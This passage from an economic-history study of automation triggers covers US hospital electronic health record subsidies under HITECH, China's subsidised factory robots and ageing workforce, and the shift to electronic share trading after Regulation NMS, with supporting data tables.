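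The American evidence suggests the opposite. In 2020 David Autor, David Dorn and three colleagues matched three decades of US patents to the companies that owned them. To separate the effects of China's growing strength from those of problems inside American industries, they used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries. They found that firms facing more competition had lower sales and profits, spent less on research and produced fewer patents. The fall in patents appears only after allowing for other trends, because computer makers faced strong Chinese competition during a boom in computer patents. The fall was largest at firms that were initially less profitable.

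The two results don't necessarily conflict, because patents measure invention, computer purchases measure adoption, and a firm may well cut research while buying more machines. A company that is losing money may not be able to afford either. But neither study measured robots or automation directly. Bloom and his colleagues also found that imports from other rich countries had no significant effect on innovation, and Japan in the 1980s resembled those countries much more than it resembled China. The evidence that competitive threat triggers automation is therefore weaker than the evidence for labour shortage, where economists could track the adoption of particular machines in particular fields.

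Recessions put related pressure on firms. In a 2018 paper, Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn used a very large collection of online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015 to compare American cities hit hard by the 2007–2009 recession with cities hit lightly. Advertisements in the hard-hit cities became about 5 percentage points more likely to ask for a certain level of education or experience, and more likely to ask for computer skills. Employers there also invested more in computers. The change was strongest in routine office jobs, which software can most easily take over.

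The advertisements still had higher requirements at the end of 2015, when jobs had become much easier to find, which suggests that employers were not just being choosier because many people were out of work. Choosiness would not explain the computers either. A recession also makes it cheaper to reorganise, because a firm that is short of orders loses little by taking people off their usual work, as NUMMI did in 1987 and 1988.

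### When a threat leads to useful automation

A company that fears a rival, whether in cars or AI, knows it is behind but may not know why. GM thought it was paying too much for labour, so it bought machines to replace workers. If it had started with the labour hours and defects per car at Toyota's Takaoka plant, it would have looked first at how people worked and how its engineers designed the cars. NUMMI gave GM a chance to do this for $100 million, its share of the starting capital, which it contributed by handing over the old plant.

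Money helps firms respond to foreign competition, since the least profitable American firms responded worst to competition from China. But GM's wealth also allowed it to put unproved machines into whole factories at once, when a poorer company would have had to test them on a smaller scale. Brokers had made much the same mistake when they rushed to computerise inaccurate records. At NUMMI, Toyota would get a small group of automated machines working properly before adding more.

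## Federal payments for electronic health records in US hospitals

In 2009 Congress approved money to help American hospitals move their patient records from paper to computers, whereas General Motors had paid for its own robots. Between 2008 and 2018 the share of hospitals with at least a basic electronic health record (EHR), a computer system for recording and ordering patients' care, rose from 9 to 98 percent. This capital subsidy seems to have caused much of the increase. It brought software into the daily work of doctors and nurses, but few of them lost their jobs to the software.

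### Hospitals before the subsidy

The early argument for EHRs was about safety. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body to the US government, estimated in *To Err Is Human* that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. Handwritten prescriptions were one source of error. Prescriptions entered on a computer would be legible, and software could check them against the patient's allergies and other drugs.

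Ten years later, fewer than 20 percent of hospitals ordered medications electronically, according to *Pre-pandemic assessment*, a study of hospital systems from 2009 to 2019. Ashish Jha and colleagues surveyed hospitals in 2008 and found that 1.5 percent had a comprehensive EHR, with 24 functions in every major clinical unit. Another 7.6 percent had a basic EHR, with ten functions in at least one unit. Among hospitals that had neither, 73 percent said they lacked the capital, 44 percent worried about maintenance costs, 36 percent cited resistance from physicians and 32 percent were unsure of the return, according to Harvard School of Public Health's *Study finds U.S. hospitals extremely slow to adopt electronic health records* (2009). A system could cost between $20 million and $200 million, and the country was in a recession.

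Wall Street brokers rushed to buy computers when their clerks' mistakes became too expensive. Brokers paid for lost certificates themselves, but patients suffered most of the harm from medical errors, and insurers often paid for the extra treatment. E, the error term in the adoption condition, includes only errors that cost the buyer money, so a hospital could believe that electronic health records would save lives and still expect to lose money on them.

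Hospitals had made more progress than the survey's headline figure suggests. *Reconsidering hospital EHR adoption at the dawn of HITECH* (Everson, Rubin and Friedman, 2020) found in the 2008 data that the median hospital already had six of the ten basic functions. In a separate 2008 survey, 73 percent of hospitals said they had at least partly installed an EHR. It is hard to know how much of this progress to credit to the 1999 report, because computers were also getting cheaper and better.

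### What the government paid for

The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act was part of the 2009 economic stimulus. It offered hospitals and doctors extra payments through Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, and Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. A hospital's Medicare payment started from a base of $2 million, depended partly on how many patients it had, and fell to zero over four years, according to ASPE, the health department's planning office. Doctors in their own practices could get up to $44,000 each. Over the life of the programme, hospitals received $21.8 billion and office-based providers $16.2 billion.

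To earn the Medicare money, a hospital had to use software certified by an independent body and show "meaningful use" of it by meeting minimum standards for a list of functions. It had to meet them for 90 days in the first year and for the whole of each later year. The conditions came in three stages, the first mostly about capturing information, as Health Information & the Law explains. Medicaid was more lenient and would also help with the cost of adopting, installing or upgrading a certified system.

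From October 2014, Medicare penalised hospitals that did not comply by reducing the yearly increase in their payment rates. CMS (2018), the agency that runs Medicare, gives the reduction as 25 percent of the increase in 2015, 50 percent in 2016 and 75 percent from 2017. If *P* is a hospital's yearly inpatient income from Medicare, *u* the normal increase and *p* the penalty, then

yearly loss = *P* · *u* · *p*

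A hospital with $50 million of such income and a normal increase of 2 percent would lose $250,000 in 2015 and $750,000 in 2017. Few hospitals incurred the penalty. A CMS official quoted in Health Data Management's *CMS Downplays Impact of 2015 Penalties for MU Non-Compliance* (2015) expected just over 200 to lose money in 2015.

The bonuses were also small compared with the price of a system. They averaged $3.3 million for each participating hospital, according to Everson and colleagues, and even the smallest systems in the Harvard estimate cost six times that. But a hospital that waited would get less money and eventually face a penalty, so the programme lowered V, the value of waiting, as well as the cost of the software.

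The act also paid for some of the reorganisation. It created 62 regional centres, with $657 million of federal funding, to help providers install and use EHRs, according to *Barriers to Electronic Health Record Adoption*. These centres mainly served small practices and small rural hospitals, so most large hospitals had to manage the change themselves.

### Eight years from 10 to 90 percent

The figures to 2015 come from ASTP's *Adoption of Electronic Health Record Systems among U.S. Non-Federal Acute Care Hospitals* (2016), and the later ones come from ONC's *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026). ASTP and ONC are two names for the federal health IT office.

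| Year | At least a basic EHR (percent of hospitals) | Comprehensive EHR (percent of hospitals) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9.4 | 1.6 |
| 2009 | 12.2 | 2.8 |
| 2010 | 15.6 | 3.6 |
| 2011 | 27.6 | 8.8 |
| 2012 | 44.4 | 16.9 |
| 2013 | 59.4 | 25.7 |
| 2014 | 75.5 | 34.4 |
| 2015 | 83.8 | 40.0 |
| 2016 | 88 | – |
| 2018 | 98 | – |

If adoption rose evenly between surveys, it passed 10 percent early in 2008 and 90 percent in the first half of 2016, so the rise took about eight years. Adoption sped up when the payments began in 2011. A logistic curve through the 2008 and 2010 figures has a growth rate of 0.29 a year. At that rate, going from 10 to 90 percent would take 15 years, which is close to the historical norm. Between 2010 and 2015 the growth rate was 0.67 a year, at which the same rise would take 6.6 years.

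This measure makes the change look more sudden than it was. It counts a hospital with nine of the ten functions as a non-adopter, and in 2008 about 28 percent of hospitals had eight or nine. Many of these hospitals lacked only electronic ordering of medications, physicians' notes or both. Everson and colleagues estimate that, allowing for mistakes in the survey answers, as many as 30 percent of hospitals may already have had a basic EHR. If so, adoption passed 10 percent before 2008, and the rise from 10 to 90 percent took longer than eight years.

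*Pre-pandemic assessment* instead averages adoption across all the functions of a comprehensive system. That average rose from 36 percent in 2009 to 91 percent in 2019. A logistic curve through those two points takes about 15 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent. Hospitals thus acquired complete basic systems quickly, but they had been adding the separate parts for a long time.

Small hospitals kept up fairly well, unlike California's small tomato growers. In 2015, 81 percent had at least a basic EHR, compared with 84 percent of all hospitals. The fixed base payment of $2 million probably helped, since it covers a larger share of a small hospital's costs.

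### How much of this the money caused

Hospitals might have bought EHRs without the payments. The Congressional Research Service cites a Congressional Budget Office forecast that 45 percent of hospitals would adopt health IT by 2019 without the act and about 70 percent with it. Actual adoption was much higher. The payments may have worked better than expected, or the budget office may have underestimated how many hospitals would adopt health IT without them.

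Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha (2017) tested the effect of the payments by comparing hospitals that could claim them with hospitals that could not. Short-term acute-care hospitals were eligible, but the American Hospital Association (2016) notes that rehabilitation, long-term care and psychiatric hospitals were not. They measured how fast adoption of at least a basic EHR rose in each group before and after the payments began. The sample included 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals (Gnagey, 2017, *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results*).

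| Hospitals | Yearly rise, 2008–10 (percentage points) | Yearly rise, 2011–15 (percentage points) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 3.2 | 14.2 | 11.0 |
| Ineligible | 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

Adoption sped up by about 8 percentage points a year more in the eligible hospitals than in the others, and Adler-Milstein and Jha attribute this difference to the act. They acknowledge that the two groups treat different patients, so the ineligible hospitals are an imperfect guide to what the eligible ones would have done without it. Healthcare Innovation's *What New Research Says About Which Federal Financial Incentives* reports that they also could not separate the effect of the payments from the effects of the certification scheme or the regional centres.

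Another weakness is that adoption was already rising faster in the eligible group before 2011. Adoption that follows an S-curve speeds up as it approaches the middle, so those hospitals would have sped up somewhat without any payments. Extending the 2008–10 logistic curve to 2015 gives an adoption rate of 44 percent. Subtracting Adler-Milstein and Jha's 8 points a year for five years from the actual rate of 84 percent gives the same figure. The agreement is partly luck, because two years of data are too few for a reliable forecast, but it suggests that natural acceleration explains little of their result.

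Children's hospitals, which could claim only from Medicaid, provide further evidence. The share with at least a basic EHR rose from 10 percent in 2008 to 55 percent in 2015. Over the same period, the share rose from 12 to 84 percent among general hospitals, which could claim from both programmes, and from 7 to 15 percent among psychiatric hospitals, which could claim from neither.

If the act raised adoption by 40 percentage points by 2015, about 1,700 of the 4,268 eligible hospitals in the study adopted electronic records because of it. Hospitals had received $20.9 billion by then, or about $12 million for each additional adopter. Much of the money went to hospitals that would have bought a system by 2015 anyway.

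Adler-Milstein and Jha suspect that the payments worked because many hospitals probably already planned to adopt EHRs in the long term, so the money may simply have made the purchase a higher priority. Payments for better quality of care, which is a less definite goal, have had mixed results. Earlier studies found no effect of HITECH on outpatient care. Only 60 percent of eligible office-based providers took part in the programme, compared with 98 percent of hospitals. A subsidy may therefore have the most effect when buyers have the staff to handle a complicated purchase and would probably have made it eventually.

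### Safety, costs and doctors' time

The adoption of EHRs is easier to show than their benefits. *Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds* reviews earlier research and reports that meeting the government's standard had no detectable effect on spending per patient or on hospitals' operating margins. The evidence for better safety is stronger, but it comes mostly from comparing hospitals with full EHRs to hospitals with little or nothing, and those hospitals probably differed in other ways too. Most studies cited in *The Impact of Health Information Sharing on Hospital Costs* found some benefit, such as fewer complications or fewer unnecessary tests. One found no effect, and another found higher costs.

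Leila Agha (2014) studied Medicare patients treated between 1998 and 2005, before the subsidy. Billed charges rose by about 1.3 percent after hospitals adopted health IT, and she found no savings even five years later and little effect on deaths or readmissions. Hospitals that bought early without a subsidy presumably expected to gain more than other hospitals did, so her results are not encouraging for hospitals that needed the subsidy.

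Electronic ordering also introduced new kinds of error. Ross Koppel and colleagues (2005) identified 22 ways the system at one teaching hospital made medication errors more likely. Some doctors, for example, mistook the dose sizes the pharmacy stocked for recommended doses. At a children's hospital in Pittsburgh, Yong Han and colleagues (2005) found that the death rate among children transferred there rose from 2.8 to 6.6 percent in the five months after it introduced electronic ordering. Staff could no longer order drugs before a child arrived, and the hospital moved its medicines to a central pharmacy at the same time. A Seattle hospital later installed similar software with more preparation and had no such rise in deaths. These are comparisons over time at single hospitals, but they suggest that the procedures around the software mattered at least as much as the software.

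Robert Hill and colleagues (2013) watched emergency physicians at a community hospital in Pennsylvania and found that they spent 44 percent of their time on data entry and 28 percent with patients. A physician could click a mouse as many as 4,000 times in a busy ten-hour shift. Paper records also take time, but the study did not measure how much, so it cannot show how much of the burden was new.

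*The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services* (2026) cites critics who call meaningful use a "check the box" programme that tracked processes instead of patients' health. It also cites research concluding that HITECH failed to encourage advanced functions such as electronic ordering. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the rise in electronic ordering of medications to nearly 90 percent of hospitals or more by 2019. The criticism applies better to the exchange of records between hospitals, since a hospital could digitise all its own records and still be unable to read another's.

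### Certification as a condition of payment

Certification let the government have software checked before it paid hospitals for using it. Developers had to meet federal criteria and pass tests run by an accredited independent body. Because hospitals needed certified software to qualify for payments, few developers could ignore the rules. On Wall Street, by contrast, the SEC described the dangers of hasty computerisation only after firms had failed.

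Certification covered the software product, but each hospital set up its own version. David Classen and colleagues (2020) reported results from a test in which hospital staff enter dangerous drug orders for imaginary patients to see whether the system warns them. The systems caught 54 percent of the potential drug errors in 2009 and 66 percent in 2018, when nearly every hospital had certified software.

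Developers also had a reason to design their software to pass the certification test. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, one of the country's largest EHR companies, and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle a lawsuit over its certification. The government alleged that the software could not retrieve standard drug codes from a complete database, as the rules required, and that the company had typed the 16 codes used in the test directly into the program. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the software also failed in some situations to check reliably for dangerous drug interactions. These remained allegations, and no court found the company liable.

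The case began when Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City, sued on the government's behalf. He received about $30 million. Customers had less reason to complain, because a provider whose software lost its certificate could lose its bonus too. The settlement required the company to pay for five years of outside scrutiny of its software quality, warn customers promptly about safety problems, and help those who wanted to switch to another product.

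Hospitals and doctors reported their own meaningful use through a website, and the government checked actual use mostly after it had paid, when auditors examined some of the claims. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Nationwide Medicare Electronic Health Record Incentive Payments to Hospitals* mentions $66.7 million of Medicaid overpayments to hospitals caused by calculation errors. The overpayments were a small share of total payments, but an audit of payments cannot show whether a system is safe for patients.

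Congress dealt with some of these gaps in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which divided responsibility among several agencies:

| Responsible body | Main task under the act |
|---|---|
| ONC | Set conditions for certification, including tests in real clinical settings and a ban on contracts that stop customers discussing safety problems |
| Inspector general of the health department | Investigate companies that obstruct the sharing of records, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
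| CMS | Reduce payments to hospitals and doctors that obstruct sharing |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Regulate software that counts as a medical device, which no longer includes most record-keeping software |

Testing in real settings began in 2022. Basic EHRs had reached half of all hospitals around 2012, so this form of oversight lagged adoption by about ten years, although certification came before most of the adoption.

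### Recording work and replacing people

The ten functions of a basic EHR let staff record information, view test results and order medications. A comprehensive system adds advice, such as a warning that two drugs interact badly, but a doctor or nurse still decides what to do. Filing clerks and people who typed dictated notes lost work, and some hospitals hired scribes to enter data while the doctor talked to the patient. The wages saved (W) on doctors and nurses were close to zero. That helps explain why hospitals were slow to buy EHRs without federal payments, and why adoption on this scale did not lead to large job losses among clinicians.

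The Cures Act made a similar distinction. The FDA generally has no authority over software that stores or displays a certified record, or over software that advises clinicians, as long as they can independently review the reasons for the advice and do not have to rely mainly on the program. Software that analyses a medical image remains a medical device, and its maker may need the FDA's permission before selling it.

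## China's factory robots, state subsidies and an ageing workforce

Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59 percent of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation represents robot makers and counts machines that move along at least three axes and can be reprogrammed for different jobs. This is the largest wave of factory automation so far, and its causes are hard to separate because wages rose, the working-age population began to shrink and officials started paying for robots, all within about ten years. By contrast, when the US government paid hospitals to buy electronic records, some hospitals could not claim the money, so economists could compare them with those that could.

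The figures below up to 2016 come from *The Rise of Robots in China* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2019), and those for 2024 come from China Daily (2025). The number of robots in use in 2010 is an estimate, calculated backwards using an average growth rate of 38 percent a year.

| Year | Robots installed in China (thousands) | Share of world installations (percent) | Robots in use in China (thousands) |
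|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – |
| 2010 | 15 | 12 | about 50 |
| 2013 | 37 | 21 | – |
| 2016 | 87 | 30 | 340 |
| 2024 | 295 | 54 | 2,027 |
| 2025 | 354 | 59 | – |

The number of robots per worker is much less certain. The International Federation of Robotics used to report 470 robots for every 10,000 Chinese manufacturing workers in 2023. In April 2026 it gave a figure of 166 for 2024, which put China 22nd in the world. The ratio fell because the federation had adopted new Chinese employment figures, which imply about 122 million manufacturing workers, whereas the old ratio implied 43 million at most. Claims that China had overtaken Germany and Japan in robots per worker relied on the old ratio.

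Nobody knows how many robots Chinese factories will eventually use, so any estimate of how long they will take to go from 10 to 90 percent of that level is a guess. Based on Cheng and colleagues' employment figures, China had about 33 robots per 10,000 workers in 2016. A logistic curve through the 2016 and 2024 figures gives a rise of about 18 years if China levels off at Japan's 2024 ratio of 446, or about 20 years if it levels off at South Korea's 1,220. Both are close to the historical norm. China's robot wave is so large mainly because its manufacturing industry is so large, and individual factories don't seem to be adopting robots unusually fast.

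### What the state paid for

China's industry ministry published guidance on robots in 2013 that set a target of 100 robots per 10,000 workers. Made in China 2025, the national industrial plan of 2015, raised the target to 150 by 2020 and called for the country to produce 100,000 industrial robots a year. A third plan followed in 2016. China easily met the target of 150 according to the old employment figures, but according to the new ones it was still short of it in 2023, with 142 robots per 10,000 workers.

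Much of the money came from provinces and cities, which commonly refunded 10 to 20 percent of what a factory spent on robots. Cheng and colleagues repeat a report that Guangdong, the largest manufacturing province, set up a $150 billion fund for automation in 2015. That figure probably includes companies' own planned spending on all kinds of equipment, since it comes to more than $2 million for each of the 68,600 robots that factories in the whole of China bought that year.

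Dongguan, a city in Guangdong, began a programme called "replacement of workers with robots" in 2014. By the end of 2015, according to People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, 1,262 firms had applied for funding, invested more than 10 billion yuan and cut 71,000 jobs. They spent about 141,000 yuan ($22,000) per job cut. A Chinese factory worker cost about $3.30 an hour in 2015, or $8,250 for a year of 2,500 hours. On these figures, the equipment would pay for itself in 32 months without a subsidy and in 27 months with a 15 percent refund. The calculation leaves out repairs and reorganisation, and city officials had reasons to exaggerate, but it suggests that many of these firms would have found the machines worth buying without a subsidy.

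The state also subsidised the companies that make robots. In 2016 subsidies provided 40 percent of the net profits of four publicly listed robot makers. The number of registered firms with "robotics" in their names rose from 221 in 2005 to 6,478 in 2015, doubling in each of the last few years of that period. In 2016 a deputy industry minister complained of too much investment in simple, low-quality robots, and that December the ministry published minimum standards for robot makers.

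Cheng and colleagues found no systematic data on robot subsidies, so it is hard to say how much money went on idle machines or false claims. There was fraud in China's subsidies for electric vehicles, where in 2016 the finance ministry caught five bus makers that had wrongly claimed about 1 billion yuan. A broader 2022 study by Lee Branstetter, Guangwei Li and Mengjia Ren covered government subsidies to Chinese listed companies between 2007 and 2018. The money tended to go to less productive firms, and even subsidies for upgrading equipment did not make them more productive. The study was not specifically about robots, and the firms that sought help may have been those with weak prospects.

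Officials have since turned to humanoid robots, which are roughly human in shape and could in principle do jobs designed for people. Reuters reported in May 2025 that state purchases of humanoids and related technology had grown from 4.7 million yuan in 2023 to 214 million in 2024. In March 2025 the government announced a venture fund for robotics, AI and other new technologies, intended to raise about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years. By November 2025 the state planning agency was warning that more than 150 companies were making humanoids and that many of the robots were similar. According to the International Federation of Robotics, the national plan for 2026 to 2030 nevertheless directs AI research towards physical uses, with robots as a main source of growth.

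### Wages, exports and cheaper robots

Robots were spreading quickly in China before the main national plans. Sales grew by an average of 35 percent a year between 2010 and 2013 and 33 percent a year between 2013 and 2016. The plans may have sustained growth as the market got bigger, but they did not visibly speed it up. Sales fell slightly in 2018 and again in 2019, during a trade dispute with the United States and a slump in car sales, although the plans were still in force.

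Rising wages fit the timing better. Real wages in Chinese manufacturing almost tripled between 2005 and 2016, growing 9.7 percent a year. Annual growth in the working-age population peaked at 17.7 million people in 2003, and that population began to shrink in 2015. But manufacturing employment rose from 62 million to 103 million between 2005 and 2016, as people moved from the countryside to the cities. So factories were short of workers only in that they wanted even more, unlike California's tomato growers, who lost most of their pickers.

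Foreign competition is another possible cause. By 2015 an hour of factory labour cost more in China than in Vietnam, Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia or India. SCCEI's *Rise of the Robots in China*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, lists the wish to keep manufacturing in the country among the reasons for automation, along with wages and labour shortage. Because China's rivals had cheaper workers, robots were a more sensible response to competition than they had been for General Motors.

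Cheap Chinese robots cannot have started the wave, because local firms made only 29 percent of the robots produced in China as recently as 2017. By 2025 Chinese brands had 55 percent of the home market, so they may be helping to sustain the wave, especially among smaller buyers. Yet foreign suppliers' sales grew by 27 percent that year, compared with 15 percent for Chinese brands (Popa, 2026, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*). Foreign suppliers therefore accounted for about 34,000 of the 59,000 additional robots sold.

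*Chinese factories embrace robot-driven production* (China Daily, 2026) reports that the federation's president, Jane Heffner, credits China's success to its national robotics strategy, and that the federation also cites the ageing population. Neither explains the differences between industries in 2025. Car makers installed 38 percent more robots than in 2024, and metal and machinery firms installed 44 percent more. Installations fell by 92 percent in textiles and by 37 percent in food and drink, where they had risen by 86 percent in 2024. A workforce ages slowly and in every industry, so orders for new factories, such as electric-car plants, more likely caused these swings.

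### A survey of 1,115 factories

National figures can't show why some factories buy robots and others don't. In 2016 Cheng and colleagues surveyed manufacturers in Guangdong, on the coast, and Hubei, inland. They chose districts and then firms at random, and got answers from 1,115 of the 1,326 eligible firms. Of the firms that answered, 8.6 percent had used robots in 2015. The share of all manufacturers was probably lower, because the survey gave larger employers a greater chance of selection and large firms were more likely to have robots.

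The table shows how much more or less likely a firm was to use robots if it had a particular characteristic. It compares firms of similar size and capital per worker in the same industry and province. For wages, departures, defects and manual work, it compares a firm with one that is one standard deviation lower on that measure. As a rough guide, chance is an unlikely explanation for an estimate if it is at least about twice the size of its standard error.

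| Characteristic of the firm | Difference in the chance of using robots (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Higher average wages | +3.1 | 1.4 |
| More workers leaving voluntarily | +2.7 | 1.3 |
| More manual work | +1.5 | 0.7 |
| Chief executive in the Communist Party | +2.4 | 1.8 |
| Exporter | +2.3 | 1.9 |
| More defective products | +0.3 | 0.9 |
| State-owned | −4.2 | 2.5 |

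Labour problems have the strongest support as a cause of automation in China. Surveyed firms lost an average of 31 percent of their workers a year through voluntary departures, and those that lost more were more likely to have robots. There is no sign that quality failures led firms to automate. But the survey covers only one year, and higher wages could be a result of robots rather than a cause if firms hire more technicians after installing them.

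Only 15 percent of the firms with robots, about 14 firms, said they had received a subsidy for them. That seems too few for direct payments to explain most purchases, though buyers would also benefit, perhaps unknowingly, from subsidies that let manufacturers charge less. Party membership is another hint of government influence. When Cheng and colleagues included all the characteristics at once, firms with a party member as chief executive were 4.8 percentage points more likely to use robots (standard error 2.0), while the estimate for wages fell to 2.3 points (standard error 1.5). Firms led by party members also had more valuable robots but not noticeably more machinery of other kinds, as one would expect if officials were encouraging robots in particular.

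### Why the triggers are hard to separate

Even perfect data on robot adoption might not show how much was due to rising wages and how much to subsidies, because each can make the other more effective. In an invented example, 5 percent of factories would buy robots with neither a wage rise nor a subsidy, 10 percent with the wage rise alone, 8 percent with the subsidy alone and 20 percent with both. The wage rise alone adds 5 percentage points and the subsidy alone adds 3, but together they add 15, so the other 7 points can't be credited to either one alone.

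| What we add first | Effect of the wage rise (percentage points) | Effect of the subsidy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wage rise | 5 | 10 |
| Subsidy | 12 | 3 |

Both rows are valid ways to divide the same 15-point increase, but the wage rise accounts for a third of it in one and four-fifths in the other. China's national figures show roughly what happened with neither trigger, in the early 2000s, and with both, after 2015. To find what would have happened with each trigger alone, economists would need similar factories that faced the same wages but differed by chance in whether they could claim a subsidy. Comparing cities does not solve the problem, because cities chose their own programmes, and those with many factories and high wages had more reason to offer one.

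### Ageing in other countries

Comparing countries is one way to separate the effect of ageing from that of Chinese policy. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared about 50 in *Demographics and Automation* (2022). They argue that middle-aged people do most of the manual work in factories, so employers run short of such workers as a population ages. They measured ageing by the change in the ratio of people over 55 to those aged 21 to 55 between 1990 and 2025, partly based on forecasts. They then compared this with the growth in robots between 1993 and 2014, allowing for differences in income, population and other conditions.

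A rise of 10 percentage points in the ratio of older to middle-aged workers was associated with 0.9 more robots per thousand industrial workers, compared with an average increase of 3. Ageing alone accounted for about 35 percent of the differences between countries in robot adoption. Robots might attract older migrants or let a country manage with fewer young people, so Acemoglu and Restrepo also predicted ageing from birth rates several decades earlier, which robots could not have affected. The link between ageing and robots held, and it was stronger in industries that relied more on middle-aged workers, which makes it less likely that some other difference between countries was responsible.

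This is good evidence that ageing encourages automation, but the effect is too small to explain China's automation. The number of robots per 10,000 workers in China rose by about 133 between 2016 and 2024. At Acemoglu and Restrepo's rate, ageing alone would produce that increase only if the ratio of older to middle-aged people rose by almost 150 percentage points, far more than in any country. Robots have become cheaper and more capable since 2014, so the same amount of ageing may now have a larger effect, but the effect would have to be many times larger to explain China's increase.

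Japan and South Korea, whose populations are also ageing rapidly, show that ageing does not ensure continued growth in robot installations. Japanese factories installed 36,219 robots in 2025, 19 percent fewer than the year before. South Korean factories have installed around 31,000 a year since 2019. Both countries already have many robots relative to the size of their workforces, so much of the demand may be for replacements. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) ranks South Korea first in the world, with 1,066 robots per 10,000 workers. The country's large electronics and car industries probably explain this as much as the age of its workforce does.

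Japan's experience does not separate the effect of ageing from that of subsidies either. From 1980, a leasing company with cheap finance from a state bank rented robots to small Japanese manufacturers. South Korea, by contrast, cut its tax credit for automation equipment by up to 2 percentage points in 2018. Its number of robots per worker still grew by 7 percent a year between 2019 and 2024, though such a small cut might have had little effect anyway.

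### Effects on factory workers

Chinese officials presented robots as a solution to labour shortages and said little about lost jobs. Dongguan's deputy mayor claimed that more than 75 percent of the firms in its programme had kept as many workers as before or hired more, and that other companies had immediately hired the few workers who left. Cheng and colleagues also thought robots had displaced few workers, because firms with robots did not dismiss more people than other firms.

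That comparison could easily miss lost jobs. A factory where 31 percent of workers leave every year can replace people with robots by hiring fewer new workers, as AT&T often did with its operators. A factory with robots may also take business from a rival, which then cuts jobs. To capture these effects, Osea Giuntella and Tianyi Wang (2019) compared whole cities in *Is an Army of Robots Marching on Chinese Jobs?* They found that employment and wages fell in cities more exposed to robots, and that strikes and protests became more common.

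In a 2022 paper with Yi Lu, they followed Chinese households over time. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots reduced employment by about 7.5 percent and hourly earnings by 9 percent, while people who kept working worked 14 percent more hours. Less educated workers suffered most. More exposed workers were more likely to take technical training or retire early. Both studies estimate exposure from the local mix of industries, so they don't show which workers lost jobs to robots. They are still better evidence of how robots affect jobs than dismissals at the firms that bought robots.

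China had basic rules on robot safety and mass dismissals before it installed most of its robots. It adopted a national safety standard for industrial robots in 2011, based on the international one. Under a labour law in force since 2008, an employer that wants to dismiss at least 20 people, or 10 percent of its staff, must explain its reasons to the union or the workforce 30 days ahead and report the plan to the local labour office. The law accepts new technology as a reason. About 60 percent of the surveyed firms had a union, but Chinese unions are not independent and have little influence over wages. The requirements also apply only to dismissals, so a factory that replaced departing workers with robots did not have to consult or notify anyone.

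## Electronic share trading in the United States after 2005

In January 2005 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) handled 79 percent of the trading in the shares it listed, and people on its floor arranged most of it. By October 2009 it handled 25 percent, and computers did nearly all the trading on every exchange. The trigger is easier to identify than it was for China's factory robots. A change in federal rules exposed the NYSE to faster rivals, and firms that traded slowly began to lose money to firms that traded quickly. The computers that brokers bought after 1968 had only kept records, but now programs also decided what to buy and sell, when, and at what price.

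### Specialists and market makers

Each stock on the NYSE had a specialist, a trader at a fixed post on the floor who ran its auction. The specialist kept the list of unfilled orders, announced the best prices and matched buyers with sellers. If many people wanted to sell and nobody wanted to buy, the specialist was supposed to buy with their firm's money to keep the price from falling sharply. In return, specialists saw orders before other traders did. Stocks that traded off the exchange had market makers instead, dealers who quoted one price at which they would buy and a slightly higher one at which they would sell. Specialists and market makers both earned money from this gap, called the spread.

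Computers could already do much of this work. Trading in NASDAQ-listed shares had been highly automated for more than a decade, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), but two rule changes had to come before the NYSE followed.

The first cause was decimal pricing. Until 2001, American share prices moved in sixteenths of a dollar, so the spread between buying and selling prices was usually at least 6.25 cents. The exchanges then switched to cents. A specialist who had earned $62.50 by buying and reselling 1,000 shares at the narrowest spread now earned $10. Because each trade earned so little, firms needed to make many more of them, which favoured computers.

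The second was Regulation NMS, which the SEC adopted in 2005. Under the old rules, a market generally could not trade at a worse price than one displayed elsewhere, even if getting the better price meant waiting for someone on the NYSE floor to respond. Regulation NMS protected only prices that a computer could trade against immediately, so fast markets no longer had to wait for slow ones. The NYSE began offering fully automated trading at its displayed prices in October 2006, and the SEC calls the regulation "an important impetus" for this change.

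The SEC's figures below are for NYSE-listed shares. The first two rows compare January 2005 with October 2009, and the other rows compare daily averages for 2005 with those for the first ten months of 2009.

| Measure | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE's share of trading (percent) | 79.1 | 25.1 |
| NYSE's average time to execute a small order (seconds) | 10.1 | 0.7 |
| Shares traded a day in all markets (billions) | 2.1 | 5.9 |
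| Trades a day in all markets (millions) | 2.9 | 22.1 |
| Average size of a trade (shares) | 724 | 268 |

The exchange lost much less business than its fall in market share suggests. Its volume fell only from about 1.7 billion shares a day to 1.5 billion, while its rivals took nearly all the growth in trading. Their share rose from 21 to 75 percent in less than five years and then levelled off. This suggests a much faster change than the historical norm of 15 years or more, although it isn't a 10-to-90 time because it measures where people traded, not how many firms used computers.

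High-frequency traders, firms that use very fast programs to make large numbers of short-lived trades with their own money, took over much of the specialists' work. Estimates of their share of American stock trading were typically 50 percent or higher in 2010. An even larger share of trading involved some kind of algorithm, since pension and mutual funds also used programs to split large orders into small ones. Unlike specialists, high-frequency traders generally had no duty to keep trading when prices fell.

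### Why every firm had to be fast

Suppose a market maker offers to sell 300 shares at $20.01, and then news raises their value to $20.05. The market maker's computer tries to cancel the offer while other computers try to buy at the old price. The exchange handles their messages in order of arrival, so a rival whose message arrives a thousandth of a second sooner makes $12 at the market maker's expense. If this happens 100 times a day for 250 days, the market maker loses $300,000 a year on one company's shares.

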